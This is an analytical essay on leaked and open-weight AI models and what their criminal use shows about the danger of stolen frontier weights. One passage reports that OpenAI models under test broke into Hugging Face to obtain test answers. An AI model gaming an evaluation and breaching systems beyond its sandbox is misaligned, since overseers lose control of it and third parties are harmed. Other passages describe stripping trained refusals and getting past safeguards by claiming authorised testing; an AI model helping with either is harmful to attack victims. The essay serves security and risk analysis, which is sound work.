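NovelAI, an American company that sells a story-writing service, launched an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later someone broke into the company's code repositories, and copies of the image model were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had made the model by training Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published that August, on anime drawings. Hobbyists ran the leaked model at home and merged it with other models, and many later anime generators are derived from it. NovelAI already let customers make sexual images, so for many users a leaked copy was mainly a way to avoid paying for a subscription.

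People have used related models for serious abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found almost 3,000 illegal AI-made images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum, where users favoured open models. But Stable Diffusion itself was free to download, so nobody can tell how much the NovelAI leak added to this abuse.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and hobbyists were soon training their own chatbots.

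In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak and warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The reported misuse was narrower. The Washington Post found people building sexually explicit chatbots on LLaMA. Of the 212 malicious products in the Malla study, two ran on a role-play model descended from an early Llama. In July, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, which ended the natural experiment by giving criminals little reason to prefer the leaked model.

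In late January 2024 an anonymous Hugging Face user uploaded Miqu, a compressed model with 70 billion parameters. Its answers resembled those of Mistral AI's closed models, and within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as an old model built on Llama 2 and did not insist on its removal. Hobbyists merged it with other models, often for stories and role-play. No crime involving Miqu is well documented, although nobody seems to have looked for one systematically.

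These leaks resemble the theft of a frontier model in that the weights spread quickly and the owners could not get them back. They are poor evidence about how much harm such a theft would do, because the leaked models gave criminals little they could not already get. OpenAI released GPT-4 11 days after the LLaMA leak, and jailbreaks for OpenAI's models were easy to find at the time. Miqu appeared ten months after GPT-4 and was still weaker.

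### The open releases of 2026

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Saxe thought the release removed an important restraint on attackers. Until then, anyone hacking with a frontier model had to accept that the developer was logging everything, so being caught once could expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 could run unobserved on eight data-centre cards "in a warehouse somewhere".

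Saxe predicted a black market in access to strong open models, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. Some sellers would provide the computing power and others the software around the model. Saxe also predicted that scammers would keep up long fraudulent relationships with little human supervision, and expected attackers to have their own breakthrough in automation, probably before the end of 2026.

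Kimi K3 followed in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in the browser tests, and suggests on that basis that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat.

GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

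On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The blogger jyn, who had no such interest, reached a similar conclusion in *a year to fix security* after the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. jyn wrote that cheap models capable of dangerous hacking were now available to everyone, and that the companies that had been using restricted models to fix flaws were running out of time.

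The refusals that Z.ai had trained into the weights were soon removed. Blanco (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that, according to Anthropic, several developers posted abliterated versions within days. Anthropic made its own version at the first attempt with about $4,400 of computing, and the refusal rate on one standard test fell from over 90 per cent to about 3 per cent. Abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model cost $5 in 2024, so this cost nearly a thousand times as much, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

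### Lambert's argument and the replies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has worked on open models, thinks the warnings went too far. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert described the reaction as "misguided open-weight fearmongering" in *Interconnects*, a newsletter and podcast. On 6 October Lambert argued that events had now tested those fears. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes that argument and answers its critics.

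Warnings in April said that a model like Mythos Preview would be disastrous in the wrong hands. Lambert argued in October that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that if Mythos Preview had accidentally got out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks as existing trends accelerated but no sudden jump in risk.

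Critics replied that nobody serious had predicted a disaster, so Lambert looked up what people had said. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers closer to reasonable. None of the three gave a date or a number of attacks, so it is hard to say at what point their warnings would have been proved wrong.

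The claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview holds up fairly well, at least for writing browser exploits. But a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and that its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months later. With a leak in April, attackers could have looked for those flaws before anyone had fixed them.

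Blanco calls Lambert's claim an interpretation rather than an audit, and notes that an attack can happen without anyone linking it to a particular model. Lambert had conceded in the October piece that there was much left to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. The piece's stronger point was that most AI-assisted attacks so far have been publicly attributed to closed models. But investigators can identify closed models more easily, so their true share may be smaller.

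By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but he felt "nervous about it" and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He still thought finding a flaw was a long way from doing harm, citing Epoch AI's attack on Firefox as an example.

### What came to light in the autumn

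A burst of bad security news, which some people called "Black October", had made Lambert nervous. On 21 and 22 October, companies disclosed serious flaws in several widely used programs. One flaw, PHP2Shell, let attackers run code without a password on web servers that use the PHP language. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight such flaws and incidents and asks whether every week will now look like this.

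Most of this was done by people looking for flaws in order to fix them. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written summary of an AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI's models had found the PHP flaws in August and that the finders kept them secret until a fix was ready. It also says the number of newly catalogued software flaws rose from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. By researcher Joshua Achiam's count, only four of roughly 16 major incidents had reportedly happened that week.

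However, attackers soon made use of the news. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October, a week after the fix came out, that hackers linked to China had exploited PHP2Shell against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

Reports of attacks run by AI agents also became more frequent. The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups that had used AI between May and August, including one that broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. The groups often got past safeguards by saying the work was authorised security testing. CrowdStrike could identify the models because all four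 groups had left their servers open to anyone.

A similar mistake exposed affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates are partners who carry out a group's attacks for a share of the ransom. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes how they ran an AI system for breaking into companies, and The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) counts about 62 targets. AI agents carried out the intrusions while a person reviewed each step. The operator also provided infrastructure to other criminals, much as Saxe had predicted, but the agents used commercial models hosted through OpenRouter. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it instead of switching models.

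Several attackers in the autumn used ARTEX, a free program that coordinates a team of hacking agents. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that one of them stole data from financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) found that a group linked to China ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October, according to Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026). This espionage group is not a small actor, but its campaign shows that attackers can already use a model from an open-weight family on a large scale. It is unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek itself or used a hosted copy.

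Two later cases fit the same pattern. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent, the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. On 2 December, Cimpanu's *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026) reported the theft of more than 50,000 passwords, keys and other credentials from over 400 organisations. The attacker got in through a flaw that had been public for a year. They used six AI tools for different jobs, so even a complete investigation might not identify one model as responsible.

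No one has publicly attributed any of these attacks to GLM-5.3, but their frequency suggests that criminals were quickly adopting agents while both open and closed models were improving.

Established gangs may be adopting AI agents more slowly. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) reports that smaller crews were trying out ARTEX and similar programs in November, but it found no sign of them among affiliates of the leading groups Akira, Qilin and Rhysida. Leading gangs may be better at hiding their use, as one of the smaller crews ran ARTEX from a server tied to its own public website. Affiliates of The Gentlemen also used agents, and *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) names that gang as the most active in Japan. Takeda found signs that Qilin was using AI too, though using AI for some tasks is different from handing an attack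 to agents.

CrowdStrike warned on 22 October that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within 12 months, according to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026). This forecast has a deadline, whereas most forecasts of what comes next are too vague to check.

### How defenders used the same models

Open models also help the people who respond to attacks. In the best-known case, Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without saying who was responsible. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI later identified the intruders as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

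Because safeguards on commercial models blocked their requests, Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, which had been free to download for about a month. *when guardrails go wrong* calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. It is a fair example, though a closed model could have done the same job if its developer had let the staff past the safeguards. The advantage of the open model was that the staff could use it in an emergency without asking permission.

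Defenders also use open models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It offers free scans to open-source maintainers, who often can't get access to restricted models such as Mythos Preview. Saxe thinks that helping defenders adopt AI quickly matters more than keeping strong models from attackers. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe says that AI has so far favoured defenders, but expects states to train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons.

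If a release helps both attackers and defenders, the number of successful attacks reflects the net effect. That number could stay flat even if many criminals used the new model, as long as defenders fixed flaws fast enough.

### What a sound comparison needs

To measure GLM-5.3's effect on crime, researchers would first need attack counts collected in the same way before and after its release. The number of catalogued flaws is unsuitable because it rises when defenders work harder. Counts of victims are better. Takeda reports that ransomware incidents in Japan rose by 4.7 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and a much steeper rise in the second half would be notable. But such figures varied a lot even before GLM-5.3. For example, the number of victims The Gentlemen listed on its website more than doubled between January and July.

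A comparison also works best when the change is sudden and nothing else changes with it. GLM-5.3 was one of three strong open models that arrived within about ten weeks, and customers could use it through Z.ai's own service before the weights came out. Criminals then needed time to learn how to run it, so any effect would have built up over months and overlapped with the effects of the other two models.

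Closed models were improving over the same period, which could lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the harm from open releases. Attackers using Claude would raise the total number of attacks, which might make the open releases look more harmful than they were. But criminals who were satisfied with Claude had no reason to try GLM-5.3, so attacks involving open models would stay rare even if those models were dangerous.

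Faster patching makes a release look safer than it would otherwise have been. So does the delay before attacks become public, because investigators often discover an attack long after it happened. CrowdStrike's findings about the four groups became public on 21 October, between seven weeks and almost six months after their attacks, while the VAPOR PANDA report appeared within days. If most cases take as long as those of the four groups, the public had heard very little about September's attacks when Lambert wrote on 6 October.

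The hardest problem is that no group was unaffected. When a country changes a law, researchers can compare it with a neighbour that didn't change its law. But anyone with an internet connection could download GLM-5.3, and everyone's software was exposed to it.

A partial substitute might be to compare attacks on targets that the model can break into with attacks on targets that it can't, though nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to break into current versions of Firefox but not Chrome. If criminals were using the model this way, attacks on Firefox users shortly after each security fix should have risen relative to attacks on Chrome users. Closed models would complicate this comparison too, unless they were about equally good at attacking both browsers.

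### How many attacks could go unseen

Even without a good comparison, we can estimate how much the lack of public reports of attacks using GLM-5.3 rules out. Suppose criminals carry out an average of *r* serious attacks a month with the model, and investigators detect and publicly trace a share *p* of them to it. The expected number of publicly traced attacks over *T* months is then *r* × *p* × *T*.

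If the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no traced attacks is e^(−*rpT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rpT* is about 3. A higher rate would have produced at least one traced attack more than 95 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the monthly rate is about 3/(*pT*).

Nobody knows the value of *p*. If investigators detect half of all serious attacks and can name the model in a fifth of those, *p* is 0.1. When Lambert wrote on 6 October, the weights had been public for about 1.3 months. With that value of *p*, the upper limit was then 3/(0.1 × 1.3), or about 23 attacks a month. By the end of November, after about three months, it had fallen to about 10 a month.

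| Share of attacks detected and traced | None traced in 1.3 months | None traced in three months | One traced in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 a month | 2 a month | 3.2 a month |
| 10% | 23 a month | 10 a month | 16 a month |
| 1% | 231 a month | 100 a month | 158 a month |

These are the highest rates consistent with no traced attacks, and the true rate could be zero. The last column applies if investigators trace one attack to GLM-5.3, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. Two traced attacks would raise it to 6.3. A single traced attack would also allow a rough estimate of the actual rate. If *p* is 0.1, one traced attack in three months suggests about 10 attacks in total, or 3.3 a month.

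If we counted attacks by anyone, including states, using any open-weight model, VAPOR PANDA's October campaign would probably be a traced case, and the limit would be 16 a month instead of 10.

Reporting delays weaken the result further. If reports take two months to appear, three months without a report provide only one month of useful observation, and the limit at *p* = 0.1 goes back up to 30 a month. With that delay, the first 1.3 months set no limit.

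The value of *p* also differs between attackers. CrowdStrike and SOCRadar learned which AI systems the attackers used because the attackers had left their servers open. For a careful group running GLM-5.3 on its own hardware, the chance of being traced could be close to zero. We could then learn almost nothing about such groups from the absence of reports.

This is better evidence about the kind of disaster Wiblin had in mind. Everyone would notice an attack that shut down a country's hospitals or banks, even without identifying the model used, so *p* is close to 1. Three months without such an attack therefore give an upper limit of about one a month. On this evidence alone, lowering the limit to one a year would take three years without a disaster.

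## Whether the evidence carries over to stolen frontier weights

Even a reliable count of attacks with GLM-5.3 would cover only a model that anyone could download. A stolen frontier model would be better, and defenders might not know it had been stolen. The thieves would probably be more capable than typical downloaders, but there would be far fewer of them. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two situations, so most conclusions about stolen models drawn from this evidence are inferences.

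### Who could steal the weights

Stealing weights from a leading AI company takes skill, money or inside access. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a company's weights. These include guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. RAND also sorted attackers into five categories and, for each category, defined a security level that would probably stop them.

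| Category | Typical attackers | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | SL1 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, such as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| 3 | Leading criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on routine operations | SL4 |
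| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | SL5 |

Small actors belong to the first three categories. The experts thought that eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond all three categories but available to states. These ratings assume the target is an average technology company with basic security, so they do not show that a criminal gang could steal a frontier developer's weights.

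Because theft is hard, it is likely that far fewer people would have a stolen model than an open one, and that a typical thief could do more with it than the record of open models suggests. Google DeepMind makes a related argument in its September 2025 safety policy, quoted in Zhang's survey of 12 developers' policies. According to DeepMind, the people a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's third category.

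This argument has two weaknesses. A disgruntled employee may need little hacking skill, and a capable thief could pass the weights to someone who couldn't have stolen them. The categories may also become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more and more powerful. This seems to have begun already, judging by the hacker who broke into 14 companies by giving Claude and Codex vague instructions.

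### The thief's model and the defenders' models

Criminals using open models have usually faced defenders who could buy better ones. A thief with a frontier model would have the best model available, possibly before most defenders could use it. The open-weight record therefore understates the danger in hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws.

Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, some security experts and open-source developers argued that releasing it would make the world safer, because every defender could use it to find and fix flaws. If they were right, a secret theft would be worse than a public release, because it would help an attacker without helping most defenders.

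In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position on open models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Anthropic profits from closed models, but Amodei opposed a ban on open ones and called for the same safety tests for both.

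The two views are compatible if they apply to different fields. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so whether defenders also have the model matters a great deal. A few months' access to a model would do much less to prepare a country for a new virus. Publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities could therefore be about as harmful as having it stolen, or worse, because more people could use it.

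### Secrecy, resale and leaks

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, several institutes tested it and companies knew that attackers could have it. Companies would have no such warning after an undetected theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that the theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the US government's ability to respond to an emergency, and recommends response plans and regular drills.

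Secrecy would also make the model harder for the thief to use. People who download open models share stripped versions, compressed copies and advice about settings. The thief would have to do this work alone or risk exposure by asking for help. The work may be difficult. GLM-5.3, for example, appeared almost useless to the Japanese institute's testers until they changed three settings.

According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, large models are also more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take them down are more effective. But the company renting out the computers would first have to find out what its customer was running.

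Much depends on whether the thief shares the model:

| What the thief does | Who can use the model | Closest evidence from open models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it secret | The thief's own group | Criminals who run models privately, whom investigators rarely see | The model is better and nobody has been warned |
| Sells access to it | Customers the thief is willing to deal with | Dark AI services and the trade in other people's model servers | The product would actually be worth buying |
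| Publishes or leaks it | Anyone who can run it | Public releases such as GLM-5.3 | The model is further ahead, and websites have a stronger legal reason to delete it |

The open-weight record is most useful as evidence about what would happen if stolen weights were leaked publicly. The thief's skill would then hardly matter, and Tse and colleagues point out that one person's copy with the safeguards removed can reach many users. The record is least useful when a thief keeps the model secret, because investigators see less of private use than of any other kind.

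A criminal gang that stole a frontier model might use it to extort the developer instead of running it. Ransomware groups already make money by threatening to publish stolen files, and a company might pay a great deal to keep its most valuable model private. If the company refused, the gang might publish the weights.

### What the thief would need to run it

RAND considers it quite feasible to run a stolen model. The thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and that a thief might be able to work it out from them. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens AISI allowed for each attempt on its simulated network would cost less than $500.

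A thief would probably pay more, because commercial providers spread the cost of their servers over many customers. Renting two servers for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters costs about $1,152 a day at the rate assumed earlier. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Renting the servers for 43 days would cost $50,000. Buying the 16 cards, at the $40,000 each that Zhang gives for an older type, would cost $640,000, or about 70 per cent of the inflation-adjusted cost of the September 11 attacks.

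Zhang's two example profiles of attackers show how differently a stolen model could affect small actors.

One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend one to six months on a plan. The researcher could not afford a day on the two servers and would be unlikely to steal the weights. A stolen model would matter to the researcher only if someone else provided cheap access to it. Zhang thinks the researcher would need help with planning more than with basic knowledge.

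The other profile is a criminal group of five with $50,000 to $1 million and a time horizon of up to a week. It could rent the servers for at least six weeks, and would mainly want the model to research targets and explain unfamiliar attack methods. Most evidence about open models concerns people like this group, or people with less money, so we can learn little from it about the researcher.

### Easier ways to get a strong model

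Many criminals already get what they want from mainstream closed models. The abuse that Anthropic (2026) describes in its September threat report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. For someone who can get past those models' safeguards, stealing a model adds privacy, access that the developer cannot withdraw, and whatever extra ability the stolen model has.

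Anthropic uses filters to block help with biological weapons, but for 11 months, until April 2026, it did not run them on conversations with contractors who provide feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapons plotter. The models' trained refusals presumably still worked, but a plotter who got one of these jobs would have avoided one of Anthropic's main protections without having to steal anything.

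These alternatives reduce the harm that a theft would add. They also make the open-weight record a poor measure of demand, because it leaves out satisfied users of closed models. If developers blocked the alternatives, a stolen model would become more valuable.

### How long a thief's advantage would last

AISI estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking. Once an equivalent open model is available, other criminals can do what the thief can do, and defenders can study the same abilities. The thief's advantage therefore has a time limit, which we can estimate:

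advantage = *L* + *h* − *u*

Here *L* is the number of months between the closed model's release and the release of an equivalent open one. The theft happens *h* months before the closed model's release, so *h* is negative if the theft happens afterwards. The set-up time, *u*, covers arranging servers, removing refusals and getting the model to work properly. This calculation doesn't appear in any of the sources, and the one-month set-up time in the table is a guess.

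| Time of the theft | Advantage with a 4-month lag | Advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months | 9 months |
| On the day of release | 3 months | 6 months |
| Three months after release | None | 3 months |

Suppose someone had stolen Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in early April 2026. In late August, a little over four and a half months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good at writing browser exploits. If the thief had needed a month to set up the stolen model, their advantage in writing browser exploits would have lasted a little over three and a half months. It would have lasted longer in long attacks on company networks, where open models seem to be further behind.

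Zhang cites figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 62 per cent of intrusions lasted no more than 30 days. In three and a half months, a hacker could therefore carry out seven intrusions of median length, one after another, and AI agents could run several at once.

Terrorist plots are often slower. Zhang also cites planning times for 272 US cases between 1980 and 2016. According to the quartiles listed, half took more than 95 days, although another sentence in the same passage implies that only a quarter did. Either way, many plotters would still be preparing when the open model came out. They would keep the stolen model, but anyone could then start a similar plot with the open one. For slow plots, theft would mainly let an attack happen a few months earlier.

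An earlier attack can still do more damage because defenders have had less time to fix flaws. The damage a theft adds therefore depends on how long the lag lasts and what defenders do during it.

### When the advantage lasts longer

The time limit applies best to a single theft of a model that the public can also use, and is much less reliable for unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI was also slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

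If a company uses a model internally for six months before release, someone who steals it at the start has an advantage of 9 to 12 months on the assumptions above. If the company never releases it, outsiders may not be able to tell when an open model has caught up. Even Anthropic was less confident about Model 2's risks than about those of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

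The calculation also assumes the thief steals only once. An intruder who stayed in the company's systems could take each new model as it appeared, so the advantage would never run out. A trusted employee might manage this, but most small actors would find it difficult because frontier weights take up terabytes and repeated copying gives the company more chances to notice.

The lag could also change. Amodei attributes part of Chinese developers' progress to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. If they succeeded, open models would probably fall further behind and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer. Leaks of research methods could instead shorten the lag. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that an employee can give away some methods in a brief conversation. Small actors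 could rarely afford to train a frontier model with these methods, but a rival developer could use them to catch up and then publish the weights.

Some dangerous abilities may never appear in open models. Open developers can leave hazardous biology out of their training data, or decide not to publish a model that fails a safety test. Tse and colleagues argue that open developers should act at lower levels of risk than closed developers do, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after release. If open developers follow this advice while closed developers keep the same abilities behind filters, a thief could gain an ability that users of open models won't have for years. The record of open models would then look reassuring because their developers had been careful, and it would be very weak evidence about the stolen model.

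### The few people who want mass harm

Most of the recorded misuse of open models is fraud, sexual content and ordinary hacking. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on AI-assisted scams, blackmail and similar crimes is limited. The greatest danger from stolen weights may come from a much smaller number of people who want to kill on a large scale. The record can show how easily criminals get and run models, but it contains almost no information about this smaller group.

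Dupont and colleagues studied messages from 1,661 people. If one person in 5,000 on criminal forums wanted mass harm, a random sample of that size would include no such person about 72 per cent of the time. Even if the researchers had established that none of the 1,661 wanted mass harm, the true share could still be as high as about one in 550, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Such people would be even harder to find in practice, because they have strong reasons to hide their plans and may not use criminal forums.

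Past failures may also be a poor guide to what these people could do with a better model. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each. The chance of completing the attack is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If a better model raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 35 per cent.

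The increase is smaller if the model can't help with every step. If three of the ten steps involve physical work and stay at 50 per cent, the overall chance of success rises to only 6 per cent, which is still about 60 times what it was before. These numbers are only illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because a skilled attacker is likely to do better at all of them. But simulated attacks have shown a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of AISI's 32-step network, while Kimi K3, released a month later, completed it once in ten attempts.

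It is unclear which steps hold people back from making biological weapons. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only an internet search. The models included OpenAI's o3, and by August 2025 an open model had come close to o3 on a related test. Stolen weights may therefore add little to the written help that open models already give. The trial used written questions, so it did not measure practical skill, and Zhang cites research that found a lack of such skill to be a serious obstacle in past weapons programmes.

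The record of criminal use is more useful for estimating harm from ordinary criminals than from people seeking mass harm. Ordinary criminals are numerous and attack often, and a better model would probably let them do more of what they already do. Few people seek mass harm, but one success could do more harm than all the other recorded cases combined, so it makes more sense to test what a model could do for them than to extrapolate from fraud.

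### How security policies treat thieves

Companies can use RAND's categories to decide which attackers to protect a model against. The third security level, SL3, is designed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and insiders. Companies at this level give fewer people access to the weights, make them use software that prevents copying, monitor sensitive activity, and maintain two independent layers of security. SL4 adds further measures against most state operations.

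Anthropic's policy made a similar distinction. The May 2025 version required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protection for models that reached certain levels of ability, including weights "highly protected against non-state attackers". *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released with this protection.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore leaves out some people whom SL3 is meant to stop, including the kind of employee who might find it easiest to take the weights.

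The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft", so that individuals and small teams do not become much more dangerous |
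| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers | Security roughly at SL4 |

The policy's provisions on new kinds of weapons concern a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. None of the policy's capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, the field with the best evidence that open models are catching up.

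Other developers' policies often describe potential attackers more vaguely. Zhang's survey of policies as of April 2026 found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Four of the 12 policies described no attackers in the two fields Zhang examined, weapons of mass destruction and hacking. Major open developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such policies.

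### Whether protection still matters when open models catch up

RAND states that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The same argument could be applied to a closed model with an open equivalent, though RAND does not do so. On this argument, a company has little reason to spend heavily to stop criminals from stealing a model if they can download its equal a few months later. Lambert's view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had got out in April lends this argument some support, though Lambert later qualified it. So does DeepMind's point that the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

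This is a form of marginal risk argument, one based on how much a model adds to the danger from existing models. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments, but if the company uses one to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its models and protections with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report.

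The argument is convincing for small actors when an older model has a true open equivalent. There is little point in guarding the older model closely against criminals who can download something just as good, although the company may still have commercial reasons to guard it. It is hard, though, to establish that two models are equivalent. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, but that does not show it was equally good at long attacks or biology.

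The argument is much weaker for a company's newest models. By the time an open model matches this year's model, the company will probably have built another, and the same security system protects both. Security therefore maintains a delay between when the company builds an ability and when everyone can use it. Whether a few months' delay is worth the cost depends largely on how defenders use the time, but the delay is more valuable for unreleased models and for abilities that open developers leave out.

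Companies also can't put off security spending until a model is dangerous enough to justify it. RAND argued in 2024 that they would have to start investing immediately to become secure enough, and SL4 builds on the measures that protect against criminals. A company that dropped those measures because open-weight models matched its own would have to rebuild them before it could protect a later model against states.
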